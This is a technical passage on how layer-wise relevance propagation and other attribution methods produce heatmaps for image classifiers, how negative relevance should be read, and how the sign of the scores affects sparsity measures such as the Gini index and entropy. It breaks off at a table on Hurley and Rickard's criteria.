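# Sparse heatmaps and negative relevance in explanations of image classifiers

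## How a heatmap is computed from a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "rooster" or "boat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose scores depend on millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why a picture received a particular score. Attribution methods give a partial explanation by assigning each pixel a number for its contribution to one class's score. These numbers form a heatmap when displayed as an image the size of the original.

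Some attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that count against a class, while others discard negative contributions during the computation. Heatmaps that keep the negative part are often sparser, meaning fewer pixels hold most of the total score. This raises the question of whether a sparser heatmap describes the network better or is only easier to read. Much of the evidence on this question comes from the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) family of methods, because a single parameter in LRP sets how much negative contributions count.

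### Scores, layers and contributions

A neural network for images passes its input through a stack of layers. VGG-16, a standard network from 2014, has 16 layers and 138 million weights and takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, according to *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* by Samek, Arras and colleagues. A heatmap for VGG-16 therefore has about 50,000 scores, one per pixel.

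Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute the activation of neuron j, the network takes the activation a_i of every neuron i that feeds into it and multiplies it by the weight w_ij of the connection. The product

z_ij = a_i w_ij

is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. The network adds up these contributions and a constant, the bias b_j. In most image classifiers a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise:

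a_j = max(0, Σ_i z_ij + b_j)

A positive z_ij raises the input to neuron j, and a negative z_ij, called an inhibitory contribution, lowers it. Because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, a contribution between two hidden layers has the same sign as its weight. In the first layer, the inputs are pixel values, which can be negative after the usual normalisation, so a positive weight can also inhibit.

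The last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its values are the class scores, or logits. The softmax function usually turns them into probabilities that add up to one, but attribution methods generally start from the logit. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also defines the quantity to explain as the logit. A softmax probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so it can rise merely because a competing class's score fell, which would confuse an explanation of one class.

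### What the pixel scores should add up to

For a linear model the explanation is easy. If the score is Σ_i w_i x_i + b, pixel i contributed w_i x_i, and these contributions add up to the score apart from the bias. A deep network offers no such list of terms. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced LRP, kept the same goal anyway. They looked for pixel scores R_p with

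f(x) ≈ Σ_p R_p

where f(x) is the class score for image x, a positive R_p marks evidence for the class and a negative R_p evidence against it.

Requiring a heatmap's values to sum to the classifier's score is a weak constraint. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two heatmaps that meet it for any network. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns the whole score to the first pixel. Neither carries any information about how the network used the image. Any such information must come from the procedure that divides the score, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every such procedure rests on assumptions. They also warn against reading heatmaps causally, since a heatmap divides up a prediction the network has already made and doesn't show how the score would change if someone altered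 a pixel.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the score layer by layer. It first runs the image through the network and stores every activation. It then gives the output neuron of the chosen class a relevance equal to its logit, and every other output neuron a relevance of zero. Starting at the output layer, each neuron j splits its relevance R_j among the neurons that feed into it, according to their contributions z_ij. Each neuron in the layer below adds up the shares it receives to get its own relevance, which it then splits in the same way. This continues down to the pixels. For colour images, adding the relevances of the three colour channels gives one number per pixel.

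If the shares that leave each neuron add up to the relevance it held, the total is the same in every layer:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_p R_p

This property is called relevance conservation. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares it to electric current, where Kirchhoff's law holds at each node of a circuit and therefore for the circuit as a whole. Computing a heatmap takes about as long as one backward pass through the network, the operation that computes gradients, so a graphics processor can produce hundreds of heatmaps per second.

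In practice, relevance is only approximately conserved, because biases absorb some of it before it reaches the pixels. In the formulation of Bach and colleagues, the inputs of neuron j receive the fraction 1 − b_j/z_j of its relevance, where z_j is the full sum including the bias b_j. A negative bias makes this fraction larger than one, so biases can also add relevance.

### Four rules for splitting relevance

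The LRP rules differ in how they turn contributions into shares. The formulas below treat the bias as one more input with an activation of 1, so z_j = Σ_i z_ij. A superscript plus marks the positive part of a contribution and a superscript minus the negative part, so z_j⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions to neuron j and z_j⁻ is the sum of all negative ones. Bach and colleagues introduced the first three rules. Montavon, Binder and colleagues later introduced the γ-rule in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019).

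**The basic rule** (also LRP-0) makes each share proportional to the contribution:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The rule applies the same formula to positive and negative contributions, so an input that helped to activate a neuron receives a share with the same sign as the neuron's relevance, and an input that inhibited it receives a share with the opposite sign. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator z_j is close to zero and the shares can become arbitrarily large.

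**The ε-rule** adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

Adding ε shrinks all the relevance shares within a neuron by the same factor, so their signs and proportions stay the same. The shares shrink most in neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. The lost relevance is not passed on, so the total falls, and a very large ε removes nearly all the relevance.

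**The αβ-rule** sorts the contributions by sign and splits relevance within each group separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

The inputs that excited neuron j together receive α times its relevance, and those that inhibited it together receive −β times its relevance. At β = 0, the inhibitory inputs receive no relevance, so a positive class score yields a heatmap with no negative values. At β = 1, the excitatory inputs together receive twice the neuron's relevance, and the inhibitory inputs together receive the neuron's relevance with its sign reversed.

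**The γ-rule** favours positive contributions without separating the two groups:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ · z_j⁺) · R_j, with γ ≥ 0

The γ-rule multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ and leaves the negative ones unchanged. At γ = 0 it is the basic rule. As γ grows, the negative contributions shrink relative to the positive ones, and in the limit the rule becomes the αβ-rule with β = 0. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) states this limit formally.

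Suppose a neuron has 100 units of relevance and three inputs, which contribute 6, 2 and −3, with no bias. Then z_j = 5, z_j⁺ = 8 and z_j⁻ = −3. The rules split the 100 units as follows, with ε set far larger than usual to make its effect easy to see.

| Rule | Share of input with z = 6 | Share of input with z = 2 | Share of input with z = −3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 120 | 40 | −60 | 100 |
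| ε-rule, ε = 5 | 60 | 20 | −30 | 50 |
| αβ-rule, β = 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| αβ-rule, β = 1 | 150 | 50 | −100 | 100 |
| γ-rule, γ = 2.5 | 84 | 28 | −12 | 100 |
| γ-rule, γ = 15 | 76.8 | 25.6 | −2.4 | 100 |

Under the αβ-rule, the total relevance given to the inhibitory group depends on β and not on the strength of the inhibition. If the third contribution were −0.03 instead of −3, the basic rule would give that input about −0.4 units, but the αβ-rule at β = 1 would still give it −100. If a neuron has no inhibitory input, the second fraction becomes zero divided by zero. If a program sets that fraction to zero, the shares add up to 1 + β times the neuron's relevance.

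Apart from such cases and the biases, the αβ-rule conserves relevance exactly when α − β = 1. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) sorts the rules by this property. The γ-rule conserves total relevance. With other weights, the αβ-rule multiplies it by the same constant at every neuron of a layer, which one can correct afterwards. The ε-rule has no such constant, since its losses vary from neuron to neuron.

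Conservation fixes the sum of the scores, but positive and negative relevance can both grow as relevance passes down through the layers, as long as they offset each other. For a starting relevance of 1, Binder and colleagues prove that after t layers the positive scores add up to at most 2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t, and the negative ones to no less than −2^(t−1) · β · (1 + β)^(t−1). For one layer at β = 1 the limits are 2 and −1, and the example in the table reaches both. At β = 0 no negative scores arise, and the total stays between 0 and 1 however deep the network is. These bounds are worst cases, and a real network need not come near them, but they loosen quickly with depth when β is above zero.

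A user can apply different rules to different layers. Samek, Arras and colleagues use the ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron receives input from all neurons of the layer below, and the αβ-rule with β = 0 in the convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input from only a small patch. The pixel layer often has its own rule, which accounts for the range of possible pixel values. Heatmaps labelled "LRP" can therefore come from rules that treat inhibition quite differently, so the label means little without a list of the rules used.

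### Two conventions for β

The αβ-rule appears in two equivalent forms. This report uses the one with α − β = 1 and a minus sign in front of β, as do Montavon, Samek and Müller and, more recently, *EVO-LRP* (2025), which tunes LRP rules automatically. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) replaces α with 1 + β, which leaves β as the only parameter.

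Bach and colleagues instead put a plus sign in front of β and required α + β = 1. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) used the same convention, with α = 2 and β = −1 in its experiments. Reversing the sign of β converts these values to the convention used here, giving α = 2 and β = 1. The older convention also allows settings that the newer one rules out. Bach and colleagues illustrate their formula with α = β = 1/2, which would be β = −1/2 here and would give inhibitory inputs a share with the same sign as the neuron's relevance.

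### Other attribution methods

Several other methods start from the gradient, the list of partial derivatives that measure how much the class score changes for a tiny change in each pixel. Gradient saliency scores each pixel by the size of its derivative, usually ignoring the sign. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value and keeps the sign. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image, often an all-black one, to the input image and multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM uses the grids of activations, or feature maps, in the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

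In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, gradient times input gives the same heatmap as the basic LRP rule, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) both report. The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose the relevance R_j of every neuron j in some layer equals its activation a_j times the derivative of the score with respect to a_j, as it does at the output. For an active ReLU neuron a_j = z_j, so dividing R_j by z_j leaves just the derivative. The basic rule then gives neuron i its activation a_i times the sum over j of w_ij times these derivatives, and by the chain rule that sum is the derivative of the score with respect to a_i. Inactive neurons add nothing to either the relevance or the derivative. The same relation therefore holds one layer down, and so on to the pixels. In deep networks,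 the noise of the gradient therefore carries over to the basic rule, which is one reason Samek, Arras and colleagues would reserve it for simple functions such as the topmost layers.

Outside such special cases, the methods can produce quite different heatmaps for the same image and network. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

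## What a negative score means

A negative score is usually taken to mean that the pixel counts against the class. In the attribution literature, "negative" can describe a pixel whose presence lowers the class score, an inhibitory contribution to a hidden neuron, evidence for a rival class, or a negative gradient. These often occur together, but none implies the others.

### Four uses of the word

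A network with three input pixels, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases is enough to distinguish the first two. Neuron A receives pixel 1 with weight 1. Neuron B receives pixel 2 with weight 1 and pixel 3 with weight −1. The class score is A − B. If the pixels are 5, 3 and 1, then A = 5, B = 2 and the score is 3.

The basic LRP rule gives A a relevance of 5 and B a relevance of −2. The inputs of B contribute 3 and −1 to its total of 2, so pixel 2 receives 3/2 · (−2) = −3 and pixel 3 receives −1/2 · (−2) = +1. Pixel 3 has positive relevance even though it inhibits B, because B lowers the class score. Setting pixel 3 to zero reduces the score from 3 to 2. Inhibition at a single connection therefore doesn't determine the sign of a pixel's relevance, which sums over every path from that pixel to the class score.

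Pixel 2 lowers the score, as its relevance of −3 suggests, but by less than 3. Setting it to zero raises the score by only 2 because the ReLU stops neuron B at zero. Under the αβ-rule with β = 0, pixel 1 would receive all 3 units of relevance and the other two pixels none, so ignoring inhibition also hides the support that pixel 3 gives the class.

LRP explains a single logit, so a pixel that raises only a rival class's logit scores zero, even though it lowers the softmax probability of the explained class. A negative score also doesn't identify a particular rival. In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) note that negative relevance for a wrong class does not amount to positive relevance for the true one. Evidence against one class is the same as evidence for another only when a single number decides between two classes.

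A negative gradient means that the score would fall if the pixel's value rose slightly. Suppose a linear score gives a pixel a weight of −2, and the pixel is dark, with a normalised value of −1.5. Its gradient is −2 and its contribution is +3, so the darkness supports the class, and brightening the pixel would weaken that support. Samek and colleagues make the same point about colour images, where the gradient gives a direction of colour change for each pixel but does not directly indicate whether the region is evidence for or against the class.

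A pixel's "presence" can only be measured against a reference value. Multiplying weight by value compares the pixel with zero. Integrated Gradients compares the image with a reference image, as does DeepLIFT, which passes differences in activation back through the network. With a weight of 2, a grey pixel of value 0.5 scores +1 against a black reference of 0 and −1 against a white reference of 1.

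### Evidence against the class: three cases

Samek and colleagues give the best-known example of negative relevance. They showed a 3 to a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and used LRP to explain the network's score for the class 9. A 9 has a closed loop at the top and is open at the lower left, while a 3 is open on the left in both places. The gap at the upper left received negative relevance, and the gap at the lower left received positive relevance. When LRP explains the same kind of image as a 3, the missing stroke on the left counts as strong evidence for the class, so the sign of the relevance depends on both the pixel and the class being explained.

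In this example, the pixels that count against the 9 are blank. If the program stored blank paper as zero, those pixels would contribute nothing under any of the LRP rules described above, since a contribution is a value times a weight. A gap can receive a score only if blank paper has a nonzero value or the pixel layer has its own rule. The interpretation is persuasive mainly because it agrees with what people know about digits. A more direct check would be to draw in the missing stroke and see whether the score for 9 rises.

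A second case has firmer support because the experimenters added the spurious feature themselves. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a classifier to tell smiling from unsmiling faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They put a watermark in the corner of every image and usually made it bolder on the smiling faces. In one unsmiling portrait with a bold watermark, the mouth scored positively for "Not Smiling" and the watermark negatively, which may have led to a wrong classification. If the negative scores had been set to zero, the heatmap would have shown only the mouth, and the model would have seemed to rely on a relevant feature. The watermark has nothing to do with smiling, and it counts as "evidence" here only because the model had learned to treat it that way.

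In the third case, a medical one, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise tumour tissue and interpreted negative relevance as evidence against the class "cancer" (*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*). Their heatmaps contain negative scores, even though they used β = 0 in all the convolutional layers, because they used the ε-rule in the final layer. There, a feature with a negative weight to the cancer output receives negative relevance, and the β = 0 rule passes that relevance down through excitatory connections without changing its sign.

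The amount of negative relevance in a heatmap also depends on the mix of classes in training. Hägele and colleagues compared two networks, one trained on batches with equal numbers of cancer and non-cancer patches and the other on batches that were 80 per cent cancer. The first produced heatmaps with both positive and negative relevance, while the second produced almost only positive relevance, although their overall accuracy scores were similar. So a tissue patch can lose its negative scores because the training mix moved the network's dividing line between the classes.

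Samek and colleagues raise a related problem for networks with many classes. LRP was designed for classifiers where a score of zero means complete uncertainty. Training a network to pick one of many classes only requires the correct class to have the highest score, so the point of greatest uncertainty may well lie above zero. In that case, a positive total doesn't necessarily mean that the network favours the class.

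### When all the signs flip

The αβ-rule can also reverse the meaning of every score. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) points out that the rule assumes positive activations, which ReLUs guarantee in the hidden layers but not at the logits. For example, if three inputs contribute 2, 1 and −6 to a class, its logit is −3, and the rule can give negative scores to the two inputs that support the class and a positive score to the one that opposes it.

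| Contribution to the logit | Basic rule | αβ-rule, β = 0 | αβ-rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| −6 | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum: −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

When the logit is negative, the basic rule divides by it and multiplies by it again, so the minus sign cancels. The αβ-rule divides the positive contributions by their own sum, which is positive, so multiplying by the negative logit gives the inputs that supported the class negative scores. At β = 1, the inputs that opposed the class get positive scores.

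Kohlbrenner and colleagues state this as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, saw sign flips in a related setting. When they replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, the heatmaps at β = 0 sometimes changed sign throughout, as one would expect if the random weights made the logit negative. The risk is greatest for classes the network has rejected, which are the classes a user would ask about to find the evidence against them.

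One remedy is the layer-by-layer mix of rules already described, which avoids the αβ-rule in layers near the output. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that this mix assigns negative relevance precisely to features that contradict the class, such as in an image of both a cat and a dog. But their localisation scores count only positive relevance, so their evidence for the claim about negative relevance comes from example heatmaps.

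### What each method does with the sign

| Treatment of the sign | Methods | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded on the way back | αβ-rule at β = 0, deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Inhibitory contributions receive no relevance |
| Discarded on the way back | Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | A ReLU sets negative backward signals to zero |
| Discarded at the end | Grad-CAM | A final ReLU sets negative values to zero |
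| Discarded at the end | Gradient saliency | An absolute value or norm removes the sign |
| Kept | Basic rule, ε-rule, αβ-rule with β above 0 | Excitatory and inhibitory inputs receive shares of opposite sign |
| Kept | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | The sign refers to a change from the reference image |

The theoretical argument for β = 0 comes from deep Taylor decomposition. It treats a hidden neuron's relevance as equal to its activation, which is never negative, and divides that relevance among the neuron's inputs using a Taylor expansion around a point where it is zero. Sixt and colleagues add that the method's rules for other kinds of input were also designed to keep relevance non-negative. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) dispute the starting assumption, arguing in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that relevance equals activation only in the last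 layer.

Excitation Backprop gives the same rule because it treats the backward pass as a probabilistic process, and probabilities cannot be negative. There is also a practical argument for the rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues find that the αβ-rule is robust to gradient noise in deep networks and gives visually pleasing heatmaps, but they warn that it hardly distinguishes between classes when applied to a whole network.

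Guided backpropagation and deconvolution send a signal backwards through all the weights, including the negative ones, and set the signal to zero wherever it becomes negative. (Guided backpropagation also blocks it at neurons that were inactive for the image.) The β = 0 rule, by contrast, ignores inhibitory connections but passes on negative relevance from higher layers. Samek and colleagues see one advantage in the backward ReLU of deconvolution. Ordinary gradients switch abruptly between on and off at each ReLU, whereas the backward ReLU is continuous, which helps the method pick up features of a whole object. But because the backward ReLU removes negative signals, the method cannot show evidence against a class, such as the missing stroke in the 9. These heatmaps can still contain negative values, since no ReLU follows the last step down to the pixels, but the negative signals from higher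 layers have already been removed.

Gradient saliency loses the sign because it uses a norm to combine each colour pixel's three derivatives into one number, whereas LRP sums over the channels and keeps the sign. Grad-CAM applies a ReLU as its final step, so a user can leave it out and look at the signed map.

Samek and colleagues justify keeping the sign by conservation, arguing that redistributing the whole output loses neither positive nor negative evidence. But conservation alone does not ensure that negative evidence is kept, since the αβ-rule at β = 0 also preserves the total while dropping every inhibitory contribution. According to Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach and colleagues justified β = 1 by saying it was reasonable to weight excitation more heavily than inhibition, because ReLU neurons fire only when their input is positive.

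DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them mix. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, as it did for pixel 3 in the small network above. Unlike most of the other methods Sixt and colleagues examined, DeepLIFT is sensitive to the network's later layers, but a version they tested without this mixing lost that sensitivity. In their view, negative relevance is needed for heatmaps that depend on the whole network.

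### Contrastive LRP

Some methods make the sign part of their design. Gu and colleagues developed contrastive LRP because the β = 0 heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were almost the same on images that contained both animals. Their method computes one heatmap for the class and another for an opposite concept, such as "non-zebra", then subtracts the second from the first and sets negative values to zero. Both heatmaps start with the same total relevance, so the differences add up to zero before the last step, which removes as much negative relevance as it keeps positive relevance.

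Gu and colleagues build the opposite concept in two ways. The first spreads the class score evenly over all the other classes, so a negative difference marks a pixel that matters more to those classes. The second reverses the signs of the weights leading to the class, so inputs that inhibit the class score excite its opposite. The subtraction then amounts to an αβ-rule with α = β = 1 in the last layer and β = 0 in the layers below, which means inhibition counts only in the last layer. The final heatmap shows none of the resulting negative scores.

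Gu and colleagues tested the method on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced a 9 × 9 patch around each heatmap's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell.

| Heatmap used to choose the patch | Average drop, AlexNet | Average drop, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
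| LRP, β = 0 | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP clearly improved on plain LRP on AlexNet, an older and shallower network, but only slightly on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did better than both. The test also used only one patch per image. A second test checked whether the strongest part of the heatmap lay inside a box drawn around the object, and contrastive LRP did consistently better than plain LRP. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations for similar classes remain similar. Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction does not fix the underlying problem, because the two heatmaps being subtracted differ so little.

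### Relative Attributing Propagation

Nam and colleagues instead use negative relevance to mean low influence. They start from a fault they see in the αβ-rule, which can give almost no relevance to a neuron that strongly excites some neurons and strongly inhibits others. When they propagated the excitatory and inhibitory parts separately through VGG-16, both highlighted the same places on a dog. Combined at β = 1, the two largely cancelled and left small positive and negative spots side by side.

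Their method, Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP), therefore ranks neurons by the size of their influence. It works in three steps:

1. In the layer below the output, it replaces each relevance with its absolute value and rescales the values to preserve the total. A neuron that strongly opposed the class now has high positive relevance.
2. In each further layer, it shares out relevance among the excitatory inputs as the β = 0 rule does. It also gives the inhibitory inputs a positive amount, in proportion to their part in the neuron's total input.
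3. Since this hands out too much relevance, it subtracts the excess in equal parts from all active neurons. Those with little influence fall below zero.

In the earlier example, a neuron has 100 units of relevance and inputs that contribute 6, 2 and −3. If we add a fourth active input that contributes 0, RAP first gives the excitatory inputs 75 and 25, and the inhibitory input 100 · 3/11, or about 27.3. These scores total about 27.3 more than the neuron's 100 units, so RAP subtracts a quarter of that excess, about 6.8, from each of the four inputs. The resulting scores are about 68.2, 18.2, 20.5 and −6.8. The inhibitory input now ranks above the weaker excitatory one, and only the input that contributes 0 has a negative score.

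On photographs, RAP places positive relevance on the object and negative relevance on the background. Nam and colleagues measured this with a ratio that is lower when positive relevance lies inside the object's bounding box and negative relevance outside it. On VGG-16, RAP scored 0.25 and the αβ-rule at β = 1 scored 0.62. But the measure treats negative relevance on the object as an error, which suits RAP's definition and penalises any method that finds real counter-evidence there.

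Another of their experiments is more relevant to the ordinary reading. Nam and colleagues set the lowest-scoring pixels to zero, 100 at a time, up to 4,000. The networks' accuracy barely changed with RAP, as it should if those pixels hardly matter, but fell quickly with the other signed methods. If those methods' negative pixels only lowered the correct class's score, deleting them should have raised accuracy. Nam and colleagues caution that an increase is not guaranteed, because deletion also distorts colours and shapes, but the result fits their observation that negative and positive pixels lie close together on the object, where deleting one damages the other.

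### R-LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru report that negative pixels appear near the object rather than in the background. Their rule, R-LRP, multiplies each contribution by the receiving neuron's relevance and divides by that neuron's number of inputs, which avoids the basic rule's division by sums close to zero. An inhibitory connection still reverses the sign, so a negative score keeps its usual meaning.

Nyiri and Gibaru tested the rule by keeping only the highest-ranked pixels, blacking out the rest and checking whether the network still recognised the image. On a modified version of MNIST, accuracy fell as the share of pixels kept rose from about 20 to about 80 per cent. On pictures of cats and dogs, it rose sharply beyond 80 per cent, when the negative pixels were restored. They conclude that these pixels matter to the decision. A simpler explanation for the rise may be that an almost complete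 picture looks more like the training images than one with many pixels blacked out.

They then ranked pixels by absolute value, which placed strongly negative pixels early. On the digits, 5 per cent of the pixels were enough for more than 98 per cent accuracy in every class, and the negative pixels appeared to lie closest to the digit. They conclude from this and from similar heatmaps of photographs that negative contributions help to locate the object. But the ranking ignores the sign, so the size of the scores is what locates the object in these heatmaps. The sign did matter when they kept very few pixels. Accuracy was then lower than with the signed ranking, which they attribute to negative pixels that lowered the score of the recognised class. This explanation fits the ordinary reading. The position of the negative pixels fits it too, because an extra stroke close to a digit could turn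 it into a different one.

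## How the sparsity of a heatmap is measured

Researchers put a number on a heatmap's sparsity in several ways, which can disagree about which of two heatmaps is the sparser. Most of them start from each pixel's share of the total, ignoring the sign:

p_i = |R_i| / Σ_j |R_j|

Here R_i is the score of pixel i, and the shares of all N pixels add up to one.

### Five measures

The simplest measure is the fraction of pixels whose share exceeds a threshold ε:

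fraction above threshold = (1/N) · #{i : p_i > ε}

A low value means a sparse heatmap. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, includes this measure. The result depends on ε, and a sensible ε depends on the image size. In a heatmap of 50,000 pixels, for example, the average share per pixel is 0.00002.

A threshold on the raw scores, without dividing by the total, can also miss relevant areas when a class covers many pixels. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give the example of a satellite image with a large area of farmland and a small built-up area. The network gave both classes similar scores, but LRP had to spread the farmland score over many more pixels. Relevance reached 0.18 per pixel for the built-up area and only 0.02 for the farmland, so with a threshold of 0.05, none of the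 farmland would count as relevant.

The Gini index needs no threshold. Economists devised it to measure inequality of wealth, and Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to the absolute values of attributions to show that a certain kind of training makes them sparser. To compute it, one sorts the absolute scores from smallest to largest, c_1 ≤ c_2 ≤ … ≤ c_N, and takes

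G = 1 − 2 · Σ_k (c_k / Σ_j c_j) · (N − k + ½) / N

The weight (N − k + ½)/N is largest for the smallest score, so G falls when small scores make up more of the total. If all pixels have equal scores, G is 0. If one pixel has the entire total, G is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.75 for four pixels and almost 1 for a photograph.

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed entropy as a measure of an explanation's complexity. It is 0 if one pixel holds all the relevance and log N if all N pixels hold equal shares, so low entropy means high sparsity. They use natural logarithms, while the examples below use base 2, which gives the entropy in bits. They want low entropy because people cannot process much information at once, but they accept that an explanation using every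 feature may still be faithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such criteria, says entropy is convenient to compute but may not always match what people mean by complexity.

All three measures so far need only the heatmap. Effective complexity, which Nguyen and Martínez (2020) introduced in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, also needs the model. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that one must keep to preserve the prediction within a tolerance ε:

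k* = min {k : expected loss with only the top k features fixed ≤ ε}

Effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features, k*, that keeps the model's output close to the original, as measured by a loss, while the other features vary. A low k* means that the remaining features can be ignored because their effect is small, even if it is not zero. Nyiri and Gibaru's test of how few pixels a network needs to recognise a digit measured something similar. A heatmap that concentrates its score on the wrong pixels has a high Gini index but also a high k*, because the prediction fails until the right pixels are included. Effective complexity therefore depends on both sparsity and faithfulness, and a good value could reflect either.

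Samek and colleagues measured the file size of each heatmap saved as a PNG, which loses no information, and as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. They wanted heatmaps to be "as sparse and non-random as possible", and file size depends on both properties. A heatmap with the same score everywhere compresses to a very small file, although its Gini index is 0. They used file size as a secondary criterion alongside a perturbation test, and LRP heatmaps were simpler by file size than those of two other methods.

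They also computed a different entropy from the one defined above, using a MATLAB function that sorts pixels into bins by brightness and takes the entropy of the bin counts. For a completely even heatmap, all pixels fall into one bin, so this entropy is 0, while the entropy of Bhatt and colleagues is at its maximum. Two papers that both report "entropy" may therefore rank the same heatmaps in opposite orders.

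### How the sign changes the result

The first three measures take absolute values, so evidence against a class counts as much as equally strong evidence for it. Removing the negative scores first can change the result greatly. For example, a heatmap with pixel scores 4, 1, −3 and 0 has three nonzero scores, but only two after the negative score is removed.

With absolute values, the sorted scores are 0, 1, 3 and 4, and their shares are 0, 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8. The Gini weights are 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The products of the shares and weights add up to 18/64, so G = 1 − 2 · 18/64 = 0.44. The entropy is 0.125 · 3 + 0.375 · 1.415 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.41 bits. Setting the −3 to zero instead leaves only the 4 and the 1, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

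| Treatment of (4, 1, −3, 0) | Values measured | Gini index | Entropy (bits) | Pixels with more than 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 4, 1, 3, 0 | 0.44 | 1.41 | 3 |
| Negatives set to zero | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Shifted so that the lowest score is zero | 7, 4, 0, 3 | 0.39 | 1.49 | 3 |

The network and the attribution method are the same in all these rows. Setting the negative score to zero nearly halves the entropy and raises the Gini index by half. The threshold measure also indicates a sparser heatmap at 10 per cent, but at 15 per cent the count is two pixels in both of the first two rows.

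The last row shows the result of rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, as Klotz and colleagues say is typical, before measuring sparsity. Rescaling gives the pixel with no relevance a positive value and sets the pixel with the strongest evidence against the class to 0. In a real heatmap, where most scores are close to zero, it gives nearly every pixel about the same positive value and can remove most of the measured sparsity. Using the signed scores directly doesn't work either, because sorting them by signed value and dividing by their sum of 2 gives a Gini index of 2.75, which is outside the index's range.

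Removing negative values can make a heatmap less sparse. In the heatmap (1, 1, −10, 0), most of the absolute relevance is in the negative pixel. Setting that pixel to zero leaves two equal nonzero pixels, so the Gini index falls from 0.63 to 0.50 and the entropy rises from 0.82 bits to 1 bit.

These examples remove negative scores from a finished heatmap. LRP with β = 0 leaves out inhibition at every layer, which also changes the positive scores, so we can't tell from the four-pixel example whether a β = 0 heatmap will be more or less sparse than one at β = 1. But a fair comparison must treat the sign of the scores the same way in both heatmaps. Setting negative scores to zero changes only the β = 1 heatmap, because a β = 0 heatmap for a positive class score has none.

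### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

The case for the Gini index comes largely from *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008), which compares 15 measures. Hurley and Rickard worked in signal processing, where a sparse representation captures a signal with a few large coefficients. They listed six ways a sparsity measure should respond to changes in the values, four of which come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality.

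The table shows each criterion applied to the values (0, 1, 3, 5), with the Gini index and the entropy of Bhatt and colleagues after the change.

| Criterion | Change | Sparsity should | Gini index | Entropy (bits) |
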